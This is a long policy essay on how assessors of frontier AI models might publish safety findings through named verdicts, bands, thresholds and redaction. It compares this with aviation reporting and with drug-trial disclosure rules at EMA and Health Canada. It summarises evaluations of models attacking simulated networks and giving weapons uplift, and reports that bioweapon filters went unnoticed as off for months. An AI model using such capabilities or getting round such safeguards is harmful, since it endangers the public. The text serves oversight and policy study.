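A named finding can also become evidence in a lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death lawsuits against major AI companies have multiplied. If a report showed that D had known about its 41% failure rate for months, a plaintiff's lawyer would want to use the report in court. D's lawyers might then advise the company to write less down and tell the assessor as little as possible.

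American aviation deals with this by treating everyday mistakes differently from accidents. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so people do not have to admit mistakes directly to their regulator. NASA removes the names of people and airlines before publishing a report. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

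The system has received more than two million reports, which suggests that people will describe their own mistakes if they feel safe doing so. But there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many reports people would have made without the protection. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also cannot be used to measure how common a problem is or whether it is becoming rarer. Removing names works better in a system with many thousands of potential reporters than it would with a handful of AI developers.

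After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board names the airline and publishes its view of the cause. US law bars the use of the board's own accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though courts can still admit its investigators' factual findings. Legislators could give AI assessors similar protection, so that a report could name a developer without becoming evidence against it. An assessor cannot offer this protection by contract, because its promises to a developer do not bind the courts or the people who sue. It could still follow aviation practice by leaving names out of voluntary near-miss reports and naming developers when serious harm has occurred.

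### Deadlines, minimum standards and lists of refusals

An assessor can give D time to repair its model before naming D. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before they publish it. Hibbard and colleagues suggested that hospitals might react less negatively if they first received a round of results privately. D would have the strongest reason to improve before the deadline, while it could still influence what readers learn.

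The deadline has to be fixed before testing starts, or D will keep asking for more time. The assessor should then retest with new attacks, because D may have blocked only the old ones, and publish both results. Publishing "41% in March, 7% in June" gives D credit for the repair. If the assessor published only the 7%, developers could release poorly protected models and leave it to the assessor to find the faults. The main drawback is that D's customers would spend three months using a model that the assessor knows is weak.

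Naming only developers that fall below a minimum standard would put pressure on D without ranking A, B and C by differences that may be due to chance. The results from Wisconsin offer some support for this approach, since the clearest gains were among hospitals with poor scores. But C would have little reason to improve on 6% if the limit were 10%.

The assessor also has to allow for chance when a model's failure rate is near the limit. If a model's true failure rate were exactly 10%, its measured rate would exceed 10% in nearly half of all tests with 200 attempts. Naming a developer only if the measured rate reached 15% would reduce the chance of naming the developer of such a model to about 2%, and D would still be far above the threshold. However, a developer that expects to fail can avoid being named by declining to be tested, unless the tests are compulsory or the assessor also names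 developers that refuse.

A list of the companies that refused to take part reveals no confidential results and breaks no promise, since those companies never signed an agreement. It also removes one obstacle to unraveling, because readers can see who could have produced a score and declined. The assessor should publish the terms it offered and let companies give their reasons, since a company might reasonably refuse to give its model weights to a tester with poor security. The list would also need to state how much access each participant gave. Otherwise D could stay off it by agreeing to a single afternoon of tests on its safest model.

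## Threshold verdicts and bands in place of scores

An assessor can name only the developers that fall below a minimum standard, without giving their scores. Alternatively, it can publish a threshold verdict, such as "above 10%", or a band, such as 25–50%, and withhold the exact figure.

A band hides the exact score, but readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the score is. If a model solves 49 of 100 tasks, the assessor can report 49% with a 95% confidence interval of about 39–59%. Intervals calculated this way contain a model's true long-run success rate in about 95% of tests. With 10,000 tasks and the same score, the interval would shrink to 48–50%. A band of 25–50% would stay the same however many tasks the model tried, because the assessor chose its width to hide the score. The band also doesn't account for chance, so a model that scored 49%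 would be placed in it even though its true rate could be 53%. An assessor that publishes a band should therefore also state how many tasks the score is based on.

### Five models and one line

Suppose a developer releases five models in a row. An assessor tests each on 100 hacking tasks and has decided that any model that solves more than 50% of them needs stronger safeguards.

| Model | Score | Change | Verdict | 25-point band |
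|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | | Below | 0–25% |
| 2 | 27% | +15 | Below | 25–50% |
| 3 | 41% | +14 | Below | 25–50% |
| 4 | 49% | +8 | Below | 25–50% |
| 5 | 53% | +4 | Above | 50–75% |

If the assessor publishes only the verdicts, the public reads "below" four times and then "above". Outsiders can't see the scores approaching the threshold, and the only change they see comes with the smallest of the four increases. A legislator who would have started work on a new law at 41% has no reason to start until the fifth model.

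The last two verdicts may also differ by chance. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true rate and n is the number of tasks. Near 50% with 100 tasks, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 7 points, so two equally capable models would differ by four points or more over half the time. Model 5 had about a 30% chance of getting "below" if its true rate is 53%, and Model 4 had nearly a 40% chance of getting "above" if its true rate is 49%.

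The bands show that Model 2 did better than Model 1. They then stay the same while the score rises from 27% to 49%, and change when it reaches 53%. Ten-point bands would show most of the trend, but they would also narrow each score to within ten points.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report that accompanied the model in June 2026, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on a test of knowledge about viruses as notable. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, had scored 0.82 and 0.81, but Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Threshold verdicts alone would have suggested that the newest model had lost a dangerous skill. Because Anthropic published the scores, readers can see how small the drop was. The company attributes it to shorter answers that often left out small steps that earned credit under the marking scheme.

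### The statistical cost of a split

Statisticians have long warned against dichotomizing, which means replacing a measurement with two categories. If scores follow a bell curve with a known spread and the threshold is at their median, verdicts have an efficiency of 2/π for estimating the average, so 100 verdicts estimate it about as precisely as 64 exact scores. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (2006), Altman and Royston compare a median split to throwing away a third of the data.

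The loss grows as the line moves away from the median. If the line is z standard deviations from the average, the efficiency is

φ(z)² / [Φ(z) · (1 − Φ(z))]

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the line, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below it. At the median, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and half the curve lies on each side of the line, so the efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%. It falls to 44% one standard deviation from the median and 13% two standard deviations away. Developers usually set lines for dangerous capabilities well above what most models can do at the time, so 64% is close to the best case.

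Replacing scores with pass/fail verdicts also obscures trends. Cohen's *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) calculates that splitting one of two related measurements at the median reduces their correlation to about 80% (√(2/π)) of its true size. Splitting models' scores this way would make progress across release dates look less steady than it was.

### The case for verdicts

A verdict answers the question a developer or regulator has to decide, often whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Readers cannot answer that question from a score of 49% unless they also know how hard the test was and what level would be worrying.

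Verdicts also help avoid false precision. For Mythos 5, Anthropic combined automated tests with several exercises in which scientists used the model, and the results have no natural common unit. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that the exercises behind such judgements may involve fewer than ten experts, and only three for chemical weapons. Turning their opinions into "6.3 out of 10" would make the result look far more exact than it is.

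A single verdict reveals little to rivals. It carries at most one bit of information, and less if everyone expected the answer, whereas a score in whole percentages can carry almost seven. A competitor that reads "below 50%" cannot tell whether the model scored 12% or 49%.

Readers of a threshold verdict need to know how the assessor resolves doubt. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it treated the model as if it could and applied the matching safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but an "above" verdict can then mean only that the assessor could not show the model was below the threshold.

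### Overlapping bands and repeated verdicts

Two bands can reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose one body reports that a model scored "40 to 60" on a test and another reports "55 to 75" for the same result. Readers can work out that the score must be between 55 and 60, a range of 5 points instead of the 20 in each published band. This inference is invalid if the two bodies ran different tests, but some readers will still combine the bands.

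The simplest protection is for everyone to use the same band edges. Two bodies that both use 0–25, 25–50, 50–75 and 75–100 will always publish the same band for the same result, so the second report gives readers no further information about the score.

A small change that moves a score into a new band can still reveal roughly what the score was. If a developer announces that an update raised its score by three points, and its band changes from 25–50% to 50–75%, the old score must have been at least 47%.

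Each additional threshold verdict an assessor gives can narrow down the confidential score. "Above 40%" and "below 50%" together put it in a 40–50% band. An official who keeps answering yes-or-no questions about the score can give it away entirely, since seven well-chosen questions are enough to identify any whole percentage (2⁷ = 128 possible sets of answers). The assessor should set its thresholds in advance and refuse to add others.

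### Ranges in California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include the number of data points, but developers may give this number in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing. The size of a dataset can matter commercially, and xAI sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give up trade secrets. A range is a reasonable compromise because the public rarely needs an exact count.

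However, the law does not set the width of the ranges, so each developer can choose its own, and wide ranges hide growth. If the edges are powers of ten, such as 1–10 trillion and 10–100 trillion data points, a dataset that doubles in size will move to a higher range only about 30% of the time. Adding edges near 3 trillion and 30 trillion would raise that to about 60%. Readers also need to know what a developer counts as a data point, since a single document may contain thousands of words.

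Developers must publish a new summary before they release a substantial modification, so one developer can publish two overlapping ranges for the same dataset. If it gives 1–5 trillion one year and 3–10 trillion the next, and the dataset has not changed, a rival can infer that the true figure is between 3 and 5 trillion. Using the same range boundaries each time would prevent this.

### Anthropic's reworded threshold for novel weapons

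A verdict can also change, or fail to change, because someone has moved the threshold. If the assessor in the example raised its threshold from 50% to 60% before testing Model 5, the public would read "below" five times in a row, even though Model 5 scored 53%.

Anthropic changed a threshold of this kind in 2026. Its policy on catastrophic risks has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, CB-2. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* compares the old and new wording of CB-2. The old version applied to models that could help threat actors create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The new one, which took effect on 26 May, applies to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier.

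Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this means that a well-resourced team could do everything from designing the weapon to spreading it with the model's help, but without the model would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may do that if specialists are the main barrier, but it counts fewer kinds of help, since a model can help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, objects that Anthropic treats scarce expertise as the only bottleneck that matters. Both commentaries also criticize the system card for calling the change a clarification.

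The verdicts before and after the change look the same:

| 2026 | Model | Wording of CB-2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Old | Not crossed |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | New | Not crossed |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | New | Not crossed |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | New | Not crossed |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | New | Not crossed |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | New | Not crossed |

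The April verdict comes from *CB Threat Models*, an online summary. The others come from Anthropic's system cards or commentaries on them. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing had changed during the year.

But Anthropic described the June verdict as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Mythos 5 was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, so it could not replace most world-class experts, though Anthropic thought it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success" in developing novel biological weapons. By September, Anthropic held "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold.

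The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a similar finding from Anthropic's August risk report. The company's models may give relevant threat actors significant help, but they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, "crossed" would have been at least a reasonable verdict by the summer. The verdicts have therefore all been "not crossed" partly because the wording changed.

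The timing made the change look worse, because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 two days later and a more capable model, Mythos 5, in June. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that a company may loosen its rules if it has good evidence, but wants the bar to be much higher than it is now, especially when a release is pending. Otherwise, the company can always find a reason why a particular threshold crossing should not count.

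Despite the June verdict, Anthropic added filters that restrict advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and limited fuller access to vetted users. Mowshowitz expects AI companies in general to act on an obvious danger even if the model is technically below the threshold, and to find a way around the threshold if crossing it seems harmless. If he is right, the verdicts are a poor guide to what a company will do, and readers should look at the safeguards as well.

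### The November verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but asks what higher number would have changed that judgment. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers can see that the time estimate has risen, but without a stated limit they cannot judge how much more it would have to rise to change the verdict.

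They also cannot put together a long series from Anthropic's system cards. In June, graders estimated that an exercise on crop disease would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That was a different problem, so the drop from 72.5 to 15 days does not mean that newer models help less.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's method will catch a sudden jump in capability before it happens. This is reasonable, since a model can improve modestly for several releases and then overcome the weakness that had been holding it back. Publishing scores would not solve this, because if Model 2 in the example had scored 53%, nobody could have predicted it from Model 1's 12%. Testing unfinished models during training would give the developer more chances to notice a jump, and Anthropic does test several versions, but the public usually finds out only when the company releases the final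 one.

Mowshowitz disagrees outright with another November verdict, on automated AI research. A model can cross this threshold if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, probably because AI is doing more of the research. A few days before the verdict, the evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3, which leaves open whether the true figure is above 2.

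Anthropic had specified in July that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. METR's estimate could therefore be above 2 without contradicting Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised its wording in both April and July.

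### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical, which divide models into three bands. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real systems. It also gives that rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

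GPT-5.6 Sol was in the High band. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical, and it later rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. Britain's AI Security Institute considers that both models' break-ins at Zero Energy, its simulated company network, support that rating. The results fit the second part of the definition better than the first, because they come from one simulated network rather than many real systems.

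Here the change of band reflects a large change in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the security company's own tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. A reader who saw only the ratings could not distinguish this jump from the four-point step between Models 4 and 5, or know that the newer model still had limits.

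### Distance to the line and advance warning

The assessor in the example could publish more than a verdict without giving exact scores. It could allow for chance, state in coarse steps how far the result is from the threshold, or set a warning level well below the threshold, here 25%.

| Model | Score (not published) | Verdict allowing for chance | Distance to the line | Warning at 25% |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
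| 1 | 12% | Below | More than 25 points below | No |
| 2 | 27% | Below | 10–25 points below | Yes |
| 3 | 41% | Unclear | Within 10 points | Yes |
| 4 | 49% | Unclear | Within 10 points | Yes |
| 5 | 53% | Unclear | Within 10 points | Yes |

To allow for chance, the assessor says "below" or "above" only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on one side of the line. Model 3's interval is about 31–51%, so its verdict is "unclear", two releases before the plain verdict changes. The assessor no longer reports a difference between Models 4 and 5 that the evidence doesn't support. If the developer has to strengthen its safeguards whenever the verdict is "unclear", it has a reason to pay for more thorough testing.

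The coarse distances show the approach best. Ten points is about two standard errors, so readers can also use "within 10 points" to judge roughly when luck could decide the verdict. But rivals learn more too, because they can place Model 4 between 40% and 60%, or between 40% and 50% if the assessor also publishes the plain verdict.

Some tests make it easy to report how far a model is from a threshold. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack built by the AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. If AISI had recorded only completed attacks, every earlier model would have scored zero.

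CB-2 has no such scale, but Anthropic could report the number of stages of weapons development, such as design or formulation, in which a model can replace a specialist. It already said in June that this may be possible in "a few areas". It should probably give only the number, since naming the stages could help someone plan an attack.

The warning level must be low enough to allow for a typical improvement and random measurement error. In the example, the largest gain between releases was 15 points, and two standard errors add another 10, which puts the warning level at 25%. Model 2 triggers the warning three releases before a model crosses the line. A jump from 12% to 53% in a single release would still give no warning.

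Anthropic once had a buffer for this purpose, a sixfold margin in the scale of training between its current models and a threshold. It dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it could not predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. In the same update, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous abilities with a weaker "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint still leads to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but no longer automatically requires the safeguards themselves.

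A developer can also use one of its own models as the warning level. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It could do this without first deciding whether the new model had crossed the AI research threshold, which was becoming hard to rule out. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that intermediate levels would also counter a bias towards "not crossed". That seems plausible, because a company has less to lose by admitting it needs more tests than by admitting its model could help someone build a new weapon.

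### Old and new lines together

When an assessor moves a threshold, it can keep giving verdicts on the old one for a year or two. For Model 5, it would report "above the old threshold of 50% and below the new threshold of 60%". Readers would see that the model had crossed the original threshold and could judge whether the change was justified. The two verdicts together place the score in a band of 50–60%, so rivals learn more than they would from one verdict.

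For CB-2, two sentences would be enough, one on whether the model significantly helps threat actors and one on whether it can replace a leading specialist. Anthropic's August statement comes close to this. The company also keeps earlier versions of its policy online, many with the changes marked, so readers can check what each verdict meant. But most people will see only the verdict in the latest system card, so the old threshold needs to appear there.

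An assessor may also have to correct an old verdict when it learns something new. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low". It later discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not been running for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. In August, The Next Web reports, it changed the February rating to "low". Without that correction, a "low" in August would have looked like a new rise in risk, even though part of the problem already existed in February.

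"Low" and "very low" are also bands, but they have no stated boundaries. Anthropic raised its August rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against human intentions, from "very low" to "low". It wrote that it made the change because it was less certain, and that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Readers who saw only the two ratings would assume that the models had become more dangerous.

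## Redaction of commercial information in published drug trial reports

Redaction keeps the results and removes only marked passages, whereas bands and verdicts replace a result with something coarser. The effect of redaction therefore depends heavily on who chooses the passages and what reasons they must give. The most developed precedent is the publication of drug trial reports. A company that wants to sell a new drug must give regulators its full trial reports, which can run to thousands of pages. Regulators in Europe and Canada now publish many of these reports with some passages blacked out.

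The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, used to keep trial reports secret. In 2007 two Danish researchers asked it for reports on two anti-obesity drugs, and EMA refused, citing the makers' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman criticized the refusal in 2010, and EMA changed its policy. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the agency has since chosen to interpret the public's right of access very widely.

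### How Policy 0070 works

EMA adopted its publication policy, Policy 0070, in 2014. The revised text, EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), covers the company's overview and summary of the clinical evidence and its report on each study. The study reports come with the study plan, the statistical methods and a sample of the form that doctors filled in for each patient. EMA publishes these documents even if the application failed or the company withdrew it, but only after the decision on the drug, so that outside pressure cannot affect the decision. It does not publish individual patient data, and the policy does not cover the manufacturing part of an application.

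The process starts with a list of the documents EMA expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to agree or object. Around the time EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion on the drug, the company submits a copy with every proposed redaction marked and a table of justifications. According to LexBlog, the company must identify what is innovative about the redacted information and explain exactly how publishing it would cause harm. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* tells companies to mark words and figures, and discourages them from proposing to redact whole pages or tables.

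EMA then accepts or rejects each proposal, and the company prepares a final version for publication. EMA's *Clinical data publication* explains that black boxes with a red label cover commercial information and light blue boxes cover personal data, so readers can see why each passage is missing.

A company that disagrees with EMA about redactions can go to court. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) says that if the company asks the court for an urgent order, EMA publishes a version with the disputed passages hidden and replaces it after the court rules on that request. EMA does not publish its assessments of proposed redactions, which is a weakness because outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike.

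### What counts as commercially confidential

EMA defines commercially confidential information as non-public information whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. It presumes that clinical data generally do not qualify. An annex to the policy lists possible exceptions, including details of laboratory tests the company developed and study goals that suggest future uses of the drug. Publishing such a goal too early could prevent the company from getting a patent.

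The guidance has a longer list of information that EMA does not accept as confidential. It includes:

- the main outcomes that a study measured, and its statistical methods
- the study plan, any changes to it and the reasons for them
- the reasons for the planned number of patients
- the purpose and outcome of audits and inspections
- the names of contractors that helped run the trial.

The two lists conflict in places. For example, the annex allows that exploratory goals may be confidential, while the guidance lists exploratory outcomes among the information EMA will not treat as confidential. A proposed redaction has to satisfy both lists, so the stricter one prevails. EMA updated the guidance in May 2025, but its *Summary of changes to the External guidance on the implementation* (2025) mentions no change to what EMA refuses to treat as confidential.

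### Suspension, restart and the Canadian scheme

EMA published the first reports in October 2016 but stopped in December 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It resumed publication for COVID-19 medicines in 2020 and more widely in September 2023, according to *Legacy procedures*, an EMA presentation (Fernández López, 2024). The 2023 restart at first covered only medicines with new active substances. Since May 2025 the policy has applied to all new drug applications and to new forms, strengths or uses of existing drugs. It excludes generics and biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs.

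EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures that year, about as much as in 2024. The documents came to more than 2.4 million pages. But EMA had earlier stopped publishing for most medicines for almost five years. It had created the policy itself and could suspend it when it was short of staff.

People could still request documents under the EU's access law, but that can be slow. According to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025*, the agency received 732 requests in 2025, and 421 were still queued.

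Canada put its scheme into law in 2019, and the rules for drugs are in Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019). The scheme, as described in Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information in Drug Submissions and Medical Device Applications*, ends the confidentiality of certain clinical information once the regulator has made its final decision. Health Canada can then publish that information without arguing about each passage from scratch.

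Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher* describes the two exceptions in the proposed rules, which would still let companies hide tests or methods that only the manufacturer uses and information that gives competitors clues to a drug's future uses. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* explains how companies prepare documents for release and which categories of information they may ask to redact.

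Unlike Policy 0070, the Canadian scheme also covers medical devices. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reports that Health Canada aims to publish within 120 days of starting the process and had posted 166 records by 14 November 2025. The two regulators are testing a joint procedure in which one reviews the redactions and both publish the result.

### How much companies asked to hide

EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) shows that in its first year of publication, EMA released 1,308,244 pages from 54 procedures and accepted commercial redactions on 134 of them, or 0.01%.

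Companies had asked for more. They made 454 proposals, and EMA rejected 345 of them (76%), sometimes for several reasons at once:

| Reason for rejection | Proposals |
|---|---:|
| Insufficient justification | 216 |
| Information already public | 172 |
| Nothing innovative about it | 61 |
| Publication in the public interest | 57 |
| Irrelevant justification | 50 |

Half of the rejected proposals would have redacted information that was already public, so many companies probably proposed redactions out of habit. Of the 109 proposals that EMA accepted, 39 concerned the exact amounts of a drug's ingredients, 24 concerned laboratory methods and 18 concerned plans for future development. The last two categories are close to the Canadian exceptions.

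The 0.01% figure makes drug companies look more open than they are, because the manufacturing information they most want to protect is mostly in documents that EMA doesn't publish. It also doesn't measure how important the redacted passages are.

The rejection rate is more useful for judging whether outside review matters. Without a review, companies could have made all 454 redactions, about four times as many as EMA allowed. They might have made even more, since companies probably propose fewer redactions when they expect a reviewer to check their reasons. These figures are from 2016–17, and EMA's annual report for 2025 doesn't include a newer rejection rate for commercial redactions.

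### Patients' privacy and the 0.09 limit

Companies also have to prevent readers from identifying patients. EMA recommends that each patient's risk of being identified not exceed 0.09. This risk is one divided by the number of patients who share the same visible details. If ten patients in a trial have the same sex, age range and region, the risk for each is 0.1, which is slightly too high. With twelve such patients, it falls to about 0.083, which is low enough.

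This is much the same idea as Sweeney's k-anonymity. If eight companies fit the description of an unnamed AI developer, the risk of identifying it is 1 in 8 (0.125), so even a description that fits every leading developer might fail the test.

EMA lets companies justify a different limit or assess the risk without calculating it. In the first year, companies calculated the risk for only four of the 54 procedures, using a limit of 0.09 each time. By 2025 they were calculating it for 31 of 92 procedures and combining calculation with judgement for another 17.

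Companies withheld far more information from readers to protect privacy than to protect commercial secrets. In half of the first year's procedures, they blacked out all case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients, such as those who had serious side effects. In 11 procedures, they blacked out adverse reactions throughout the study reports. EMA now generally bars companies from redacting whole narratives and requires them to justify any exception.

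But EMA comments on a company's method of protecting patients' privacy without formally approving it. A company that cannot redact the details of a death as commercially confidential may therefore still be able to redact them on privacy grounds. An AI developer could similarly redact an embarrassing passage by calling it hazardous, so an assessor needs to review redactions whatever reason the developer gives for them.

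Redaction can also fail for technical reasons. In 2017 a company sent EMA a file in which the redactions were not locked, so readers could see what was underneath. A member of the public noticed the day after publication, and EMA removed the documents within hours. It judged the risk to patients negligible, but if the file had contained instructions for a weapon, removing it that quickly could not have made the mistake harmless.

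### The 2020 court rulings

On 22 January 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against two drug makers that wanted to stop EMA from releasing reports. The cases concerned requests under the access law, not Policy 0070, but EMA tries to apply consistent standards to both.

PTC Therapeutics objected to EMA giving another drug company a trial report on Translarna, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. MSD Animal Health wanted to protect toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment. Both argued that EMA should presume such reports confidential as a whole. EU courts had accepted a similar presumption for some other files, such as those on company mergers. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the court on the cases, had sided with the drug makers.

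The court held that EMA does not have to presume that the documents are confidential and may examine them passage by passage. A company that objects must explain how releasing a particular passage would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests. The risk must also be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. A general warning that a rival might misuse the data was not enough.

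An AI developer that objected to publishing a page about its safeguards would fail the court's test if it argued only that competitors could learn from the page. It might pass if it could truthfully say that line 12 gives a filter setting that took it a year to find and that a rival could copy the next day.

### What the full reports revealed

In 2003 an analysis of ten trials, most of them never published in full, concluded that the flu drug Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by more than half. Governments later stockpiled it, and Britain alone spent about £424 million. Tom Jefferson, Peter Doshi and colleagues, who were reviewing flu drugs for the Cochrane research network, spent years trying to get the full trial reports from EMA and the maker, Roche.

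Their 2014 review used the reports of 20 Tamiflu trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. It also made some patients nauseous.

A 2015 analysis of individual patients' data, with funding from Roche, again found fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed flu. Access to the reports did not end the argument, but it let researchers outside the company test a claim on which governments had spent heavily. The review depended on study plans, definitions of outcomes and statistical methods, the kinds of information EMA now refuses to redact. In comments that EMA collected, Jefferson welcomed Policy 0070, provided that redactions "are kept to a bare minimum".

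Study 329 shows that even a full trial report may understate a drug's harms. The trial tested the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, and a 2001 article described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in 2015 and found that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo. They counted 11 of the 93 patients on the drug as having suicidal or self-injuring behaviour, compared with five in the 2001 article and seven in the company's own trial report.

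Le Noury and colleagues used data on individual patients and checked some of the original case forms. They would not have obtained either through Policy 0070, and many early dossiers had redacted case narratives, which would have made the harm even harder to find.

### Rejection letters and press releases

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turns down a new drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. For years the FDA kept most of these letters confidential, so the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce. Peter Lurie and colleagues, who had access to the letters through the FDA, compared 61 of them from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases.

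Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters. For another 13, the press release matched none of the FDA's statements. In all, the companies disclosed 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%.

A press release is much shorter than an FDA letter, so the 14% doesn't prove that anyone was misled. The omissions of serious problems are more troubling. The FDA asked for a new safety or effectiveness trial in 32 letters, but companies disclosed only 19 of these requests. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned them.

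In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 rejection letters for drugs that it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs still without approval, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. Before publishing a letter, it removes trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. An AI assessor that lets developers announce their own test results should expect omissions like those Lurie and colleagues found. A redacted report from the assessor would at least let readers see that something is missing.

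### Industry's objections and the replies

Drug companies object that publication helps their rivals, and rivals do read the reports. In EMA's 2017 survey of its clinical data website, 62% of the 131 respondents came from the industry or its consultants, and some said they were looking at what competitors were doing. Drug companies also made 336 of the 732 requests for documents in 2025, compared with 137 from academics and 11 from the media. EMA can reply that one of the policy's aims is to help developers learn from each other's successes and failures.

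EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, complained in 2024 that EMA has little control over what people do with documents they request, and saw a similar risk in Policy 0070. Under that policy, users must promise not to make unfair commercial use of the reports or use them to apply for approval of a drug anywhere in the world. Companies can enforce these terms, but EMA takes no responsibility for whether users comply, and it could be difficult to prove that a distant rival had broken the terms.

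EFPIA also regards everything about the manufacturing process as confidential. Policy 0070 largely addresses this by leaving out the manufacturing files. EMA made an exception for two COVID-19 vaccines, Comirnaty and Spikevax, and in 2025 published 209 documents from their applications in consultation with the companies. The material being released includes measurements of residual DNA, which had attracted public concern.

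Companies would also like clearer rules. A commenter on related guidance asked what it means to "undermine" an economic interest, but EMA and the national regulators declined to clarify because the guidance gives only general principles for use in different settings. Under Policy 0070, however, companies can show EMA a draft redaction and get an early indication of whether it would be accepted.

Outsiders may also analyse the data badly. EMA admits that it cannot guarantee the quality of their work, but it expects them to publish their analyses so that others can check them. This is reasonable, because keeping the reports secret would prevent good analyses as well as bad ones.

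### Conditions that AI lacks

Drug companies give regulators their trial reports because they cannot sell a drug without approval. In the first year of publication, all of them also supplied redacted versions, even for drugs they had withdrawn from review. AI developers can usually release a model without first giving a regulator their full evidence.

EMA also has the final say over commercial redactions, unless a court overrules it. AI developers mostly decide what to redact in their own safety documents, including under some of the new AI laws. An independent evaluator can overrule a developer only if their contract allows it. Without that power, an evaluator that considered three-quarters of the proposed redactions unjustified would have to accept them or abandon the report.

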